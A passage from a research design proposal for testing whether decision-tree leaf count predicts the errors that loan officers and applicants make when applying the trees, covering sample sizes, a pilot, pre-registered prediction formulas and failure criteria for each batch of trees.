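| 4 to 16 leaves, from other lenders' data | Loan officers | Testing it on new models |
| 32 to 64 leaves | Loan officers | Testing it on larger sizes |
| 4 to 16 leaves, from a program that minimises leaves | Loan officers | Testing it after optimisation |
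| The second batch again | Applicants, and officers doing an audit | Testing it on other users and tasks |

In the main part, 160 officers would each apply 12 trees, three from each batch, to 10 applications per tree. Each tree would therefore get answers from 20 officers, or 200 answers in all. Another 40 officers would use the second batch to answer audit questions, such as whether the tree ever refuses someone with a clean record. Forty applicants would apply the same trees to made-up cases. At 20 seconds a question, each person would need 40 minutes, and the whole study would take about 160 hours of people's time. The larger trees and the audit questions would add to that.

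The main outcome would be the share of questions officers answer incorrectly under a time limit close to their normal working pace. The limit would keep them from making up for a harder tree by slowing down, as Lage and colleagues suspect their participants did. A short pilot should check that officers make enough mistakes to compare across tree sizes. If they answer 99% of questions correctly at every size, leaf counts can't predict much about accuracy, and the researchers should measure response time instead.

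After the first batch, the researchers would fit a formula that predicts mistakes from the number of leaves, and publish it before anyone looked at the other results. They would do the same for a second measure, the average number of questions per application, because larger trees usually have longer paths, and the longer paths may cause the mistakes. If the second measure predicted mistakes better in every batch, there would be little reason to keep counting leaves.

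They would also have to define failure in advance. One reasonable criterion is that leaf count fails on a batch if its skill is zero or less. Success would not require a skill close to 1. With 200 answers per tree and an error rate around 5%, chance alone moves each tree's measured error rate by about 1.5 percentage points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, even a perfect measure would reach a skill of only about 0.8.

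The optimised trees need an additional criterion, because a program that minimises leaves might produce trees that are all harder than their size suggests, even if the smaller ones are still easier than the larger ones. The researchers could count it as a failure if officers' average error rate on this batch were more than 2 points above the prediction. With 24 trees, the standard error of that average would be roughly half a point, so a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

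Different failures would call for different responses. If the measure failed only on trees with 32 to 64 leaves, the researchers could use it for smaller trees but not to compare a 4-leaf tree with a 40-leaf one. If it failed only after optimisation, they could still report leaf counts for ordinary trees but would need to test the trees produced by any program that minimised leaf count. If it worked for officers but not for applicants, the bank could tell its staff that the smaller tree was easier to use but would have no grounds for telling rejected applicants that it made their decisions easier to understand.
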